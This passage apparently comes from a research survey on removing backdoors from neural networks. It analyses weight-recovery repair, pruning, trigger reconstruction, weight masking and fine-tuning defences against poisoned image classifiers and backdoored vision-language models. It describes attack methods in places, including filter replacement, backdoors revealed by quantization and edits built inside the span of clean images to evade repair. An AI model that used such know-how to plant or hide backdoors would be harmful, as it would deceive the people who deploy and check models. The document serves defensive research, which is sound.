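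*ProjLens* (2026) reports this kind of structure in a very different network, the projector of a multimodal model. Subtracting the clean projector weights from the backdoored ones gave a matrix dominated by a few components, and removing the largest often weakened the backdoor significantly. This analysis required the clean weights, so it isn't a practical repair method.

Weight recovery may weaken an image-wide backdoor anyway. A repaired unit's weights are its starting weights plus a combination of clean images, whatever coefficients the fit returns. The learned part can respond to the trigger t only as far as t resembles those images. If t is perpendicular to all of them, the learned part's response is zero, even if the fit got every weight slightly wrong. This protection comes from the restriction to clean images, not from sparsity. It disappears when the clean patches span the whole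 space, as they usually do with small kernels.

### The output layer changes everywhere

Even a one-pixel trigger affects nearly every output weight. Each hidden unit starts with a random weight on that pixel, so the trigger slightly shifts the unit's input and therefore the feature it passes to the output layer. Training on triggered images then moves the output weights in the direction of these altered features. For a trigger of five pixels at full brightness, the typical shift in a unit's input before training is √(5/784), or about 0.08.

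The noise model describes a few changes of any size, but the changes here are many and mostly small. The theorems for ReLU need ε√(mn) to be small in the output layer. For 99 images with one patch each, that requires an ε far below 10%, but here ε is close to 1.

The changes may also be one-sided. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen class are higher on average than those for other classes, and adds that the abnormality varies with the trigger and the architecture. ReLU features handle a shared upward shift worse than any other kind of change.

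### Changes inside the span

Suppose the contamination is itself a combination of the columns of the design matrix, z = Aw. The owner then sees

η = Au + Aw = A(u + w).

The coefficients u + w fit this perfectly, so the least absolute error fit returns them and leaves the contamination in place. A more sophisticated fitting method over the same span wouldn't help, because in a linear model, honest training on the same inputs with some other set of labels would have produced exactly A(u + w), and the owner has no labels to tell the two cases apart.

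The false associations a network learns from wrong labels are one case. Another is a trigger that already appears in clean images, such as sunglasses in a collection of portraits. An owner who repairs the network with a training set that still contains the poisoned images puts the trigger into the design matrix and preserves the whole backdoor.

Some backdoor-like behaviour arises without an attacker. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which summarises a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural" trojans. Networks acquire these by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. The report concludes that such shortcuts make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. Recovering the clean weights would not remove a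 shortcut learned from clean images, because it is part of those weights.

### Measured weight changes in image classifiers

In deep networks, the evidence suggests that backdoors do not change the weights sparsely. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the weights of clean fine-tuned encoders from those of backdoored ones and computed the Hoyer sparsity of the difference, which is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. The values were 0.32 to 0.33, almost the same as for the changes from ordinary fine-tuning, even though the trigger covered just 1% of each image.

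That score gives a lower bound on ε. If a share ε of the entries in a long list is nonzero, the list's Hoyer sparsity is at least 1 − √ε. A value of 0.33 therefore implies that at least 44% of the weights changed, and the true share is probably close to 100%.

Part of this difference is unrelated to the backdoor, since two clean runs would differ too. When Pawlak and colleagues compared one backdoored model with several clean ones and kept only the weights that always differed in the same direction, the sparsity rose to about 0.54. Adding up these differences gave a stronger attack, while keeping a random selection of weights worked less well. The backdoor itself may therefore be sparser than the raw subtraction suggests, but by the same formula it still occupied at least a fifth of the weights.

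Measurements of neurons look more favourable to the noise model, but they don't show how many weights changed. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded how much the output of each of 512 neurons changed when they added the trigger to an image. Under common attacks, a few neurons reacted far more strongly than the rest. All the weights leading into those neurons may have changed, however, and weaker changes elsewhere don't show up. A backdoor can also be spread across the network, as it was in an attack Xu and colleagues designed that resets the most suspicious neurons after every round of training.

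Model size also matters. Reese and colleagues found that statistical searches for trojans in the weights worked best on small models, and that the traces became statistically insignificant in large, complex ones. The backdoors in those larger models would be hard to describe as a few conspicuous errors in an otherwise intact list of weights.

### Faults, rounding and deliberate edits

Random bit flips fit the noise model best. The clean model existed, very few weights change, and where a cosmic ray strikes doesn't depend on the training data. The noise still isn't independent of the inputs, though with so few errors this hardly matters. The dependence arises because flipping a bit changes a large weight more than a small one, and the weights depend on the data.

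Transmission errors can be coordinated. Suppose a linear model has been trained from zero and a receiver replaces every lost parameter with 0. Setting all the coefficients to zero fits every one of these entries exactly, so the fit fails once more than half the parameters are missing, however large the model is. A receiver usually knows which packets are missing, though, and can leave those entries out. Gao and Lafferty mention noise that replaces parameters in this way, but leave the dependence on the inputs to future work.

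The repair also works only if the damage is spread out, because it treats each hidden unit separately. If a fault wipes out all the weights of one unit in a layer of 500, that unit is lost, even though only 0.2% of the layer is affected. Gao and Lafferty suggest that localised damage would need a different approach, which "rewires" the remaining network until its predictions are close to the original ones.

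Rounding, at the other extreme, changes almost every weight (ε is close to 1), so the exact theorems are useless. Gao and Lafferty's extension for small errors in every weight (Theorem 6.1) does apply, but its guarantee is weak. With rounding levels 0.01 apart and normally distributed inputs, it limits the typical error in the repaired weights only to about 0.0125, four times the error that rounding caused. The fit would probably do better than this, since independent rounding errors largely cancel out.

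Rounding can also be part of an attack. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) demonstrates networks that behave normally at full precision but reveal a backdoor after rounding, pruning or another form of compression. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the difference between the full-precision and rounded weights as a structured change that can encode malicious behaviour. Perfect recovery would return the attacker's full-precision model, and the backdoor would reappear if someone rounded the weights again.

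Deliberate edits are often sparse, but the attacker chooses where they go. A backdoor made from a single flipped bit leaves one wrong weight among hundreds, and the fit can correct it wherever it is. Clustered edits are harder to correct. In convolutional layers, Hong and colleagues replaced entire filters with copies of the trigger pattern, typically one to three in the first layer. In those filters ε is 1, so nothing of the original is left to recover. Hong and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knows a defence can always work around it. The obvious way to work around weight recovery would be to build the edit out of clean images, so that it lies inside the span.

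### What speaks for the noise model

Lu and colleagues' theorems put no restriction on the distribution of the noise. Each weight may have its own distribution, so the noise can have a fixed pattern. If the attacker chooses the trigger without looking at the data, that pattern is independent of the data, and the training set affects only how strongly each unit learns it. The noise model is a reasonable approximation for a five-pixel trigger and a hidden layer with large patches.

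They also report that repair sharply reduced the attack success rate after poisoned training, including on networks with more than one hidden layer. These results are evidence about the method, not the noise model, because a fit restricted to clean images can remove a backdoor without recovering the clean weights. To check whether the repair depends on sparsity or only on the restriction to clean images, one could repeat the tests with a trigger that covers the whole image but looks nothing like the clean data. The repair should fail if it depends on sparsity, and still work if the restriction is enough.

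## How well does weight recovery remove backdoors, and does it extend to deeper networks?

Lu and colleagues tested weight recovery on small networks with backdoors from poisoned training. It removed the backdoor almost completely from networks trained on handwritten digits and partly from those trained on photographs. It also weakened backdoors in networks with two or three hidden layers, which the theorems don't cover. But all these networks were trained on only 99 images. In a standard deep network trained on a full dataset, the fit would have so many patches to combine that it could reproduce most of the contaminated weights exactly, including the backdoor.

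### Tests on digits and photographs

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a convolutional network with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2. The trigger turned the first five pixels of an image black, and the attacker's label was 0. They poisoned up to 30% of the 99 training images and averaged the results over 10 trials. They repeated the experiment with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, automobiles and birds.

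| | Before repair | Repair with all 99 training images | Repair with fewer training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | About 95% without poison | Roughly stable | About 5 points lower with a tenth of the images |
| MNIST, attack success rate | Rises with the share of poison, to 100% at 30% | About 33% | About 33%, even with 9 images |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Lower than on MNIST | Roughly stable | About 2 points lower with a tenth of the images |
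| CIFAR-10, attack success rate | Rises with the share of poison, to 100% at 30% | Falls sharply, but less than on MNIST | About 20 points lower with a third of the images |

Repair with images from outside the training set gave similar results on both datasets, as long as the images came from the same three classes.

After repair with nine or ten images, the digit network was still about 90% accurate. It would be right only about a third of the time if it were reset to its random starting weights. The fit had therefore extracted from the contaminated weights much of what the network had learned, which the earlier measurements of weight error could not establish.

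The wrong labels did little damage. In the linear model used earlier to analyse poisoned training, a fraction 1/(1 + Nτ) of each poisoned image's wrong label remains after repair. Five pixels at full brightness have a squared length of 5, compared with about 88 for an average MNIST image, so τ is about 0.057. With N = 30 poisoned images, about 37% of each wrong label remains. But if the poisoned images are divided evenly among the three digits, each digit still has about 23 correctly labelled images and only 10 with weakened wrong labels.

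Lu and colleagues describe the repair images as clean, so an owner repairing a heavily poisoned network with all 99 training images would need clean copies of the 30 or so that carried the trigger. An owner who can't tell which images are poisoned would do better to collect new ones.

Lu and colleagues also trained the networks with cross-entropy rather than the squared error used in the theorems. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification and depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The different loss doesn't matter for the kernels, because their change is a weighted sum of patches whatever the loss. Recovery of the output layer is less certain, because its guarantee depends on the weights staying near their starting values. Squared error stops changing the weights once the predictions equal the labels, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs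 of a correct classifier grow, so training can keep moving the weights.

### Why the attack success rate stops at 33%

Lu and colleagues call 33% the level of random guessing. A perfect classifier would get the same score, because they count all test images, and about a third of these really show the digit 0. If z is the share of triggered zeros that the network classifies as 0, and s is the share of triggered ones and twos that it classifies as 0, the measured rate is

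z/3 + 2s/3.

A network with 95% accuracy whose errors are spread evenly has z = 0.95 and s = 0.025, which gives 33.3%.

Most researchers leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class when they measure the attack success rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines the rate this way, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to MNIST. Under this definition the rate is s, so the clean network above would score 2.5%. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports MNIST experiments in which the rate for target digit 0 was 0.00 without poison and 1.00 at a poisoning level of 5%.

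The standard definition makes the MNIST result look better and the remaining problem on CIFAR-10 clearer. If the repaired network still recognises zeros, a measured rate of 33% means that the trigger has almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, a fall in the measured rate from 100% to 80% would mean that s fell from 100% to 70%, so an attacker would still succeed with 70% of images outside the target class.

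A score of 33% shows that a repair worked only if clean accuracy is also high, as it was on MNIST, because a network that guesses at random also scores 33%.

### Black pixels on a black background

MNIST digits are normally white on black, and the corners of the images are almost always empty. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used a larger trigger region on MNIST because the bottom-right 3 × 3 squares of most images are blank. Turning the first five pixels black should therefore change nothing.

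Yet the trigger must have changed something. If it hadn't, a success rate of 100% would mean the network classified every ordinary test image as 0, even though most of the ones and twos in its training set were labeled correctly. Repair would not have helped either, because wrong labels on ordinary images change the weights only in directions that clean images also supply.

"Black" may mean 255, because the original description of the MNIST files defines 0 as white background and 255 as black ink, the reverse of how most software displays them. The trigger would then be five bright pixels on the usual display. Lu and colleagues may instead have used inverted images, with dark digits on white, or subtracted the average brightness first, as many programs do. Subtracting the average makes the background negative, so setting a pixel to 0 would make it slightly brighter than its surroundings.

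The paper doesn't state the encoding. The 2023 workshop version doesn't settle it either, because the real data Lu and colleagues report there are measurements from the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset, not digits.

Under each of these explanations, the trigger is easy to remove because it is in a part of the image that never varies, but the encoding affects how repair works. If the background is 0, repair returns the weights on the trigger's pixels to their starting values, as it would in the three-pixel network. If the background has some other constant value, clean training moves the weights on all the empty border pixels by the same amount. In a network that treats the whole image as one patch, the untouched border weights then determine the repair because they outnumber the five contaminated ones.

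The corner pixels vary between photographs, which may explain much of the weaker result on CIFAR-10. A photograph of a dark scene, for example, may already have five nearly black pixels in the corner, so clean images can contain part of the trigger. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the result to the dataset's complexity. Repeating the MNIST test with a trigger in the middle of the digits would show how much the trigger's position matters.

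### Two and three hidden layers

Lu and colleagues used the same attack on networks with more hidden layers. They repaired the MNIST networks with 36 images and the CIFAR-10 networks, which had up to three hidden layers, with 69 images. The training sets again had 99 images.

Accuracy fell slightly as the researchers added layers, which they suggest may be due to overfitting. Repair lowered accuracy a little further, and somewhat more when it used images from outside the training set. The attack success rate still fell markedly when up to 30% of the data was poisoned. The CIFAR-10 networks showed the same pattern.

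These results show that the repair can weaken a backdoor in a slightly deeper network, but not that it recovers the clean weights, because Lu and colleagues measured only accuracy and attack success. They say that recovery is possible with the right design matrix for every layer, but they don't specify the matrices for the additional layers. The obvious choice is to pass the repair images through the layers already repaired, cut the results into patches, and use the patches as the columns of the next layer's design matrix.

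Removing the trigger's effect in the first layer may have been enough. If the repaired first layer produces almost the same features with and without the trigger, later layers can't respond to it, even if their weights are still contaminated. Repairing one layer at a time would show whether the deeper repairs contributed anything.

### What the tests leave out

Lu and colleagues used 99 images from three classes, whereas the full MNIST training set has 60,000 images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, each in ten classes. With so little data, the attack was weak at low poisoning rates and reached 100% success only when 30% of the images carried the trigger. Attacks on full-size datasets need a far smaller share. The recovery method has therefore been tried against a fully effective backdoor only at the highest poisoning rate tested.

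The tests are also too small to show how much work weight recovery saves by avoiding retraining. A person could check the labels of 99 images in a few minutes and retrain the network in seconds. Recovery would save much more work with a large model, but no test has used one.

Researchers usually compare defences on the same attacks and networks. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark with sixteen attacks, was built for this purpose. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, used it to run eight defences on PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Lu and colleagues tested only one trigger and did not compare their defence with any others.

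Their results can't be compared directly with published ones either. In *TARE*, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% in the benchmark's setup, but only to 37% in a different setup with a similar network and trigger. A fair comparison would require running weight recovery and competing methods on the same contaminated models.

*TARE* also shows why such a comparison needs clean networks. When Xu and colleagues applied the same eight defences to networks without a backdoor, seven lowered accuracy there too, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the networks. Some of the accuracy that a backdoored network loses to a defence would therefore be lost even without the backdoor. The five points that MNIST networks lost after repair with a tenth of the images may be a loss of this kind, since so few images can't represent everything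 the network learned.

Another useful comparison would replace the least absolute error fit with least squares and keep the same design matrix. If both fits removed the backdoor equally well, the removal would be due to the restriction to clean images, and the robust fit central to the theory would matter little in practice.

Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence and chooses a trigger that resembles features of ordinary images, such as a common texture. They list larger models, larger datasets and other poisoning attacks as future work.

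### Why the fit would change nothing in a deep network

Most kernels in modern image classifiers cover 3 × 3 positions and all the channels of the previous layer, where a channel is the map of responses from one kernel. With 64 channels, a kernel has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. If the maps are 32 × 32 and padded with zeros around the edges, the kernel is applied at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so a single image supplies more patches than the kernel has weights.

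If 576 of these patches are independent, they span the whole space, and the fit returns the contaminated kernel unchanged.

The same calculation for the four stages of an 18-layer residual network, in its usual form for CIFAR-10, looks like this:

| Channels | Size of each map | Weights per kernel | Patches per image | Images that can span the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 × 32 | 576 | 1,024 | 1 |
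| 128 | 16 × 16 | 1,152 | 256 | 5 |
| 256 | 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 64 | 36 |
| 512 | 4 × 4 | 4,608 | 16 | 288 |

The last column gives the smallest possible number of images. Real patches overlap and resemble one another, so the actual number may be higher. But near-duplicates don't help the repair much, because the fit puts no limit on its coefficients. If two patches differ only slightly, the fit can multiply that difference by a huge number to match the noise.

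In the last stage, an owner with 36 images would have only 576 patches for 4,608 weights, or 0.125 unknowns per weight. This is about the same as in the MNIST networks with one patch per image. An approximate repair of these layers might be possible, but training on all 50,000 images used 800,000 patches for the same weights, so the clean change could point in any direction, and a combination of 576 patches will generally not match it.

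The network as a whole is overparameterised, with about 11 million parameters for 50,000 training images, but the repair can't use this surplus of parameters because it fits each kernel separately.

An owner could penalise large coefficients or use only the most common directions in the patches. This would stop the fit from reproducing everything, but the exact recovery theorems would no longer apply. The result would depend on how strongly the clean and contaminated changes follow those directions.

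### Layers that depend on one another

In a network with one hidden layer, only the output weights have the problem of learning from features that change during training, but in a deep network every layer except the first has it.

A developer could avoid this problem by extending the two-stage training from the theorems. They would train the first layer, freeze it, reset the next layer to known values and train that layer on the first layer's features, which are now constant, and so on to the output. Each layer's change would then be a weighted sum of fixed inputs. But the developer would have to plan for a later repair, and training one layer at a time may give a less accurate network. This method also wouldn't reduce the number of patches.

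Errors in the repair create a further problem, because the repaired layers determine the design matrix for the next one. Gao and Lafferty stress that their method tolerates heavy noise only because the design matrix is correct. Suppose the true features are H, the clean change in a weight vector is Hu, and an imperfect repair of earlier layers gives the features H + E. The owner then sees

Hu + z = (H + E)u − Eu + z.

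Eu generally affects all the weights, even if the noise z affects only a few. Once one layer is slightly wrong, no weight in the next layer fits the computed features exactly, so exact recovery is impossible from that layer on.

Approximate recovery may still work, but the available bound gets worse with each layer. Gao and Lafferty's result for small errors in every weight multiplies the average error by 4/(λ(1 − ε)), which is at least 5 for normally distributed features, where λ is about 0.8. If the relative error grew fivefold in each of three layers, it would end up 125 times as large. Real errors may grow much more slowly, since the bound covers unfavourable cases, but this would have to be proved.

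ReLU is also a problem for deeper networks, because every layer after the first has non-negative inputs. The theorems' strict limit on noise in the output layer would then apply to nearly all the weights.

### Starting weights and training methods

The repair also depends on knowing the starting weights, but developers usually publish only the final ones. A random seed is enough only if the owner can run the same initialisation code and get the same weights.

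Fine-tuned models are an exception, because many start from a public model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspect ones and removes suspicious directions from the difference. Weight recovery could also start from the pretrained weights, but at best it would recover the weights that clean fine-tuning would have produced, so any backdoor in the public model would remain.

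Common training methods can also break the link between weight changes and inputs. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's slope. For a unit with the single training input (1, 2, −1, 1, −2), a step of gradient descent is a multiple of that input. Adam's first step is a multiple of (1, 1, −1, 1, −1), because the division removes the differences in size. The design matrix then no longer describes the directions in which training moved the weights, so even an uncontaminated network would appear damaged when fitted.

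Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, is easier to handle because the final weights still contain a scaled-down copy of the starting weights. The owner can calculate the scaling from the training settings or add the starting weights to the design matrix as an extra column.

### What a theorem for deep networks would need

Theorists can already show that gradient descent fits the training data in sufficiently wide deep networks. As *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (2022) explains, the parameters of a highly overparameterised network may barely move before the training error reaches zero. The network then behaves almost like a linear model:

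f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ is the list of all the parameters, θ₀ is the list of their starting values, and ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. Training such a model changes θ by a weighted sum of the slopes for the training examples. This suggests that we could repair all the layers at once, using a matrix with one column of slopes for each pair of example and output.

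*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the same relationship in the opposite direction, starting from the weight change and the trained network's slopes to find training inputs whose slopes could have produced that change. A repair would start from the inputs to find the clean weight change. It would also have to use the slopes at θ₀, because the owner's only trained network is contaminated.

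A joint fit would avoid two of the obstacles. Its design matrix would depend only on the starting weights and the inputs, so errors in one layer couldn't spread to the next, and the surplus of parameters would help again. An 18-layer network with 11 million parameters, 50,000 training images and ten outputs has at most 500,000 unknowns, or about 22 parameters per unknown. In the simulations with linear models, the fit withstood roughly 75% corruption at this ratio. Slopes in a deep network are much less regular than random normal data, so this figure only indicates what might be possible.

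The design matrix would have more than 5 trillion entries and take up over 20 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The larger problem is that the weights of ordinary networks don't stay close to their starting values. The hidden layers learn new features during training, which changes the slopes and makes the linear formula inaccurate. The theorem for one hidden layer already requires billions of kernels for a handful of images, and adding layers wouldn't relax that requirement by itself.

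A theorem that covered realistic networks would therefore have to bound how far the slopes or features move at ordinary widths, or assume a training method that keeps them fixed. It would also have to show that deep features still spread information over many weights, and that noise in those weights largely cancels out. If the recovery method repaired the layers in turn, the theorem would need a bound on how errors grow from one layer to the next. It should also bound the error in the predictions as well as in the weights.

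### Later work on repairing weights

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended weight recovery to standard deep networks or tested it independently. Some researchers have studied the related problem of repairing damaged models, but they used other methods and did not address backdoors.

*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) tests whether one language model can edit the damaged weights of another. On its scale of weight error, 0 means exact restoration and 1 means no improvement. When the edits were followed by a small amount of further training, the remaining error ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 across five models. Further training moved the models away from the repaired state again. For one of them, Pythia, the original perplexity was 194. It was 202 after the edits alone and 343 after the additional training. (Lower is better.)

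*Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) compares direct repair with retraining. An AI agent that knew which matrix contained the damage made nearly all its changes to damaged weights and improved accuracy by 19.66 points. Training the same matrix with Adam improved accuracy by 36.46 points, but compensated for the damage without identifying it. That may be enough for a model with a memory fault, but it is riskier with a backdoor, because training that improves accuracy on ordinary inputs may leave the model's response to an unknown trigger unchanged.

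## How do other defences edit the weights of deep image classifiers?

Most other defences change a contaminated network so that the trigger no longer affects its output but it still classifies ordinary images well, without trying to recover the original weights. The owner does not need the starting weights or the full training set, but usually needs a clean, labelled sample, typically 5% of the training set. Researchers have tested these methods on networks with 18 to 50 layers. Most of the methods have no guarantee, so the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks.

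The three-pixel network helps show how these defences differ. After the attack, its two hidden units have weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 3), and the 3 on the corner pixel is the backdoor.

### Pruning neurons

Fine-pruning, a defence from 2018, targets neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector. The owner runs clean images through the network, records how active each neuron is, deletes the least active ones and fine-tunes the rest. But Wang, Yao and colleagues reported in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that fine-pruning quickly ruined the accuracy of one of their road-sign classifiers.

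Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021) removes sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. Chai and Chen describe its two steps in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022). The first multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, using the values of δ and ξ within a small limit that most increase the error on clean images. Under this disturbance, a backdoored network tends to give the attacker's label even without the trigger. The second step assigns each neuron a 0 or a 1 and removes those assigned a 0, with the assignments chosen to keep the error low both with and without the disturbance.

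Either way, the defence keeps or deletes the whole neuron. In the three-pixel network, the second unit carries the backdoor but also recognises every ordinary picture whose second pixel is brighter. Deleting it would remove both the backdoor and half of the network's ability. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) call such units hybrid neurons and point out that newer attacks hide backdoors in them.

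One defence caps each neuron's output and leaves the weights unchanged. On the triggered picture (0.8, 0.2, 1), the first unit produces 0.5 and the second produces 2.3, so the output without caps is 0.5 − 2.3 = −1.8, which gives the wrong class. Capping the second unit at 0.4 makes the output 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which restores the right class, and no ordinary picture changes class. An optimiser finds the caps by gradually lowering them, easing off whenever accuracy on held-out clean images drops by more than the owner allows.

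### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse introduced a different approach, which involves reconstructing the trigger and then training the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut, because moving an arbitrary image into a given class normally takes a large change, but a change the size of the trigger is enough to move it into the attacker's class.

The search replaces part of each image x with a pattern Δ, using a mask m with values between 0 and 1:

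x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

For each class, the owner looks for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model assign all images from the other classes to that class. The result is a candidate trigger. If one candidate is far smaller than the rest, its class is probably the attacker's target and the candidate resembles the real trigger.

In the three-pixel network, setting the corner to 0.7 is enough to turn every picture into "the second pixel is brighter". To turn every picture into "the first pixel is brighter", one has to overwrite both of the other pixels. One pixel against two gives the backdoor away. (A real classifier has more classes, so the outlier is easier to identify.)

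The owner can then unlearn the trigger by adding it to clean images and training on them with their correct labels. For example, the picture (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) has the correct output 1, but the network outputs −0.9, so the error is −1.9. One gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the backdoor weight from 3 to about 2.87. It also raises the first unit's corner weight from 0 to about 0.13, which helps counteract the trigger. Further steps will make the network behave well, which is the aim of unlearning, but they won't restore its old weights, which is the aim of weight recovery.

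The reconstruction relies on the trigger being small and working on images of every class. Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes have no backdoor, because otherwise the small candidate triggers wouldn't stand out.

### Masking individual weights

Chai and Chen's own method, Adversarial Weight Masking, combines trigger reconstruction with a finer kind of pruning. It multiplies every weight by its own mask value between 0 and 1, so it can weaken part of a neuron and keep the rest. The masks m are the solution of

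min over m of: a·L(m) + b·[max over t of L(m, t)] + c‖m‖₁.

L(m) is the masked network's average error on clean images, and L(m, t) is its average error when the same pattern t is added to all of them. The maximum is taken over every pattern whose absolute values sum to at most r. The last term is the sum of the mask values, and a, b and c set the importance of the three terms.

The computation starts with every mask value at 1 and alternates between the two halves of this min-max problem:

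1. Start from a blank pattern, change it by gradient steps that raise the error, and scale it down if it exceeds the limit r.
2. Hold the pattern fixed and change the masks by gradient steps that lower the whole expression, keeping every mask value between 0 and 1.

In the three-pixel network, a pattern does the most damage per unit of brightness in the corner, where the weight is 3. Masking that weight to 0 protects against the pattern and does not change the output on ordinary pictures, because their corner is black. In this example, it also happens to restore the original network.

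Chai and Chen tested the defence in a one-shot setting, with one clean image per class, ten in total. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in five ways, poisoning 5% of the training images. Before the defence, accuracy was about 88% and the attack success rate was at least 97.9%. The defence reduced the attack success rate to between 8.7% and 10.7%. They count images that already belong to the attacker's class as successes, so a rate of about 10% means that the trigger has no effect. With the same ten images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left attack success rates of between 14% and 76%.

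Accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points, but by only two to four points with 500 images. It is unclear how much the penalty on the masks contributes. For the BadNets trigger and ten images, the full method gave 76.5% accuracy, while leaving out the penalty gave 80.4% in one comparison and 66.3% in another.

### Fine-tuning, and moving away from the contaminated weights

The simplest defence is to keep training the network on clean images in the hope of removing the backdoor. This fails completely in the three-pixel network, because clean images never change the corner weight. In a deep network, the trigger shares kernels with ordinary image features, so clean training can disturb the backdoor but is not guaranteed to.

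In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) backdoored an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 1% of the images. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets trigger from 88.9% to 8.4%, but it lowered the rate of a trigger called Trojan only from 100% to 99.9%.

Several methods therefore add something to the clean training. FT-SAM searches for weights that keep the network's error low even when they change slightly. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network and trains the original to imitate the copy's internal patterns. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes FST as pushing the final classifier's weights away from their starting values, and D3 as moving the whole network out of the neighbourhood of its backdoored weights.

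Weight recovery, by contrast, assumes that most of the contaminated weights are correct, so it looks for repaired weights as close to them as possible. If poisoned training changes nearly every weight, as the measurements on deep networks suggest, there is little reason to stay close. D3 did well in Song and colleagues' comparison, which gave each method 5% of the training data. Across three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the GTSRB road signs, D3 left an attack success rate of at most 2.1%. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 1.9.

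Adithya A and colleagues' method controls the direction of movement inside the network. It first averages the last convolutional layer's features for each class, which gives a prototype P for every class. The line from the prototype of class c to that of the attacker's class t, Pₜ − P_c, is roughly the direction in which the trigger pushes images of class c. Fine-tuning then adds a penalty when an image's features deviate from their own prototype in that direction. The owner has to know the attacker's class, or find it with a method like Neural Cleanse. (A variant without this requirement treats each class in turn as the target.)

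On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.3–6.8% for six attacks, including the Trojan trigger that survived plain fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points. The method was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attack success rate there was still 14–21%, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 41–48%.

They also tested face recognition with real sunglasses as the trigger, a kind of trigger that weight recovery could leave in place. The prototype method lowered the attack success rate from 86.2% to 5.0%, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%, a loss an owner might reasonably reject.

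### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the last layer

A large or image-specific trigger is hard to reconstruct pixel by pixel. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) instead reconstruct the trigger's effect on the network's features. Any trigger can change the network's answer only by changing the features that enter the final layer, which form a list of numbers h for each image. The final layer scores each class j by taking the dot product of h and a list of weights wⱼ, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

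For each class k, the method finds the shortest list s that moves every clean image into that class when added to its features:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

(The formula omits the final layer's biases, which a full comparison of scores would include.) 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images give 22,500 conditions, but only the strictest condition matters for each pair of classes, so nine per class are enough. This leaves a small problem with a single best solution. A solution always exists if there are more features than classes and the differences w_k − wⱼ are linearly independent.

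Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and w_A − w_B = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the image most firmly in B scores 10 points higher for B than for A, the shortest push that moves it into A has length 10/5 = 2. If the image most firmly in A scores 25 points higher for A than for B, the shortest push that moves it into B has length 25/5 = 5. Class A is easier to reach because it needs the shorter push, as an attacker's target class would.

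The defence then standardises the lengths for all the classes by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A class counts as poisoned if its standardised length is below a threshold. The owner then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the push s added to their features. In tests on CIFAR-10, this push closely resembled the change that the real trigger caused.

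Iwahana and colleagues used six attacks, a poisoning rate of 10% and clean data amounting to 5% of the training set. The averages over the six attacks, compared with the two strongest of eight rival methods, were as follows:

- On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy went from 93.7% to 92.2% and the attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4%. FT-SAM did slightly better on both, with 92.9% and 2.0%.
- On GTSRB with the same network, accuracy went from 94.2% to 93.9% and the attack success rate from 99.0% to 2.4%. SAU, which trains the network against shared adversarial examples, reached 0.1% at an accuracy of 92.9%.
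- On CIFAR-10 with the 50-layer ResNet-50, accuracy went from 92.2% to 89.4% and the attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7%. SAU left 2.6% and FT-SAM 6.5%, though FT-SAM kept slightly more accuracy.

The method also had the best combined score on Tiny-ImageNet. Its advantage is that it performs consistently, more than that it clearly beats other methods. FT-SAM was the best method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but it left an average attack success rate of 34% on GTSRB.

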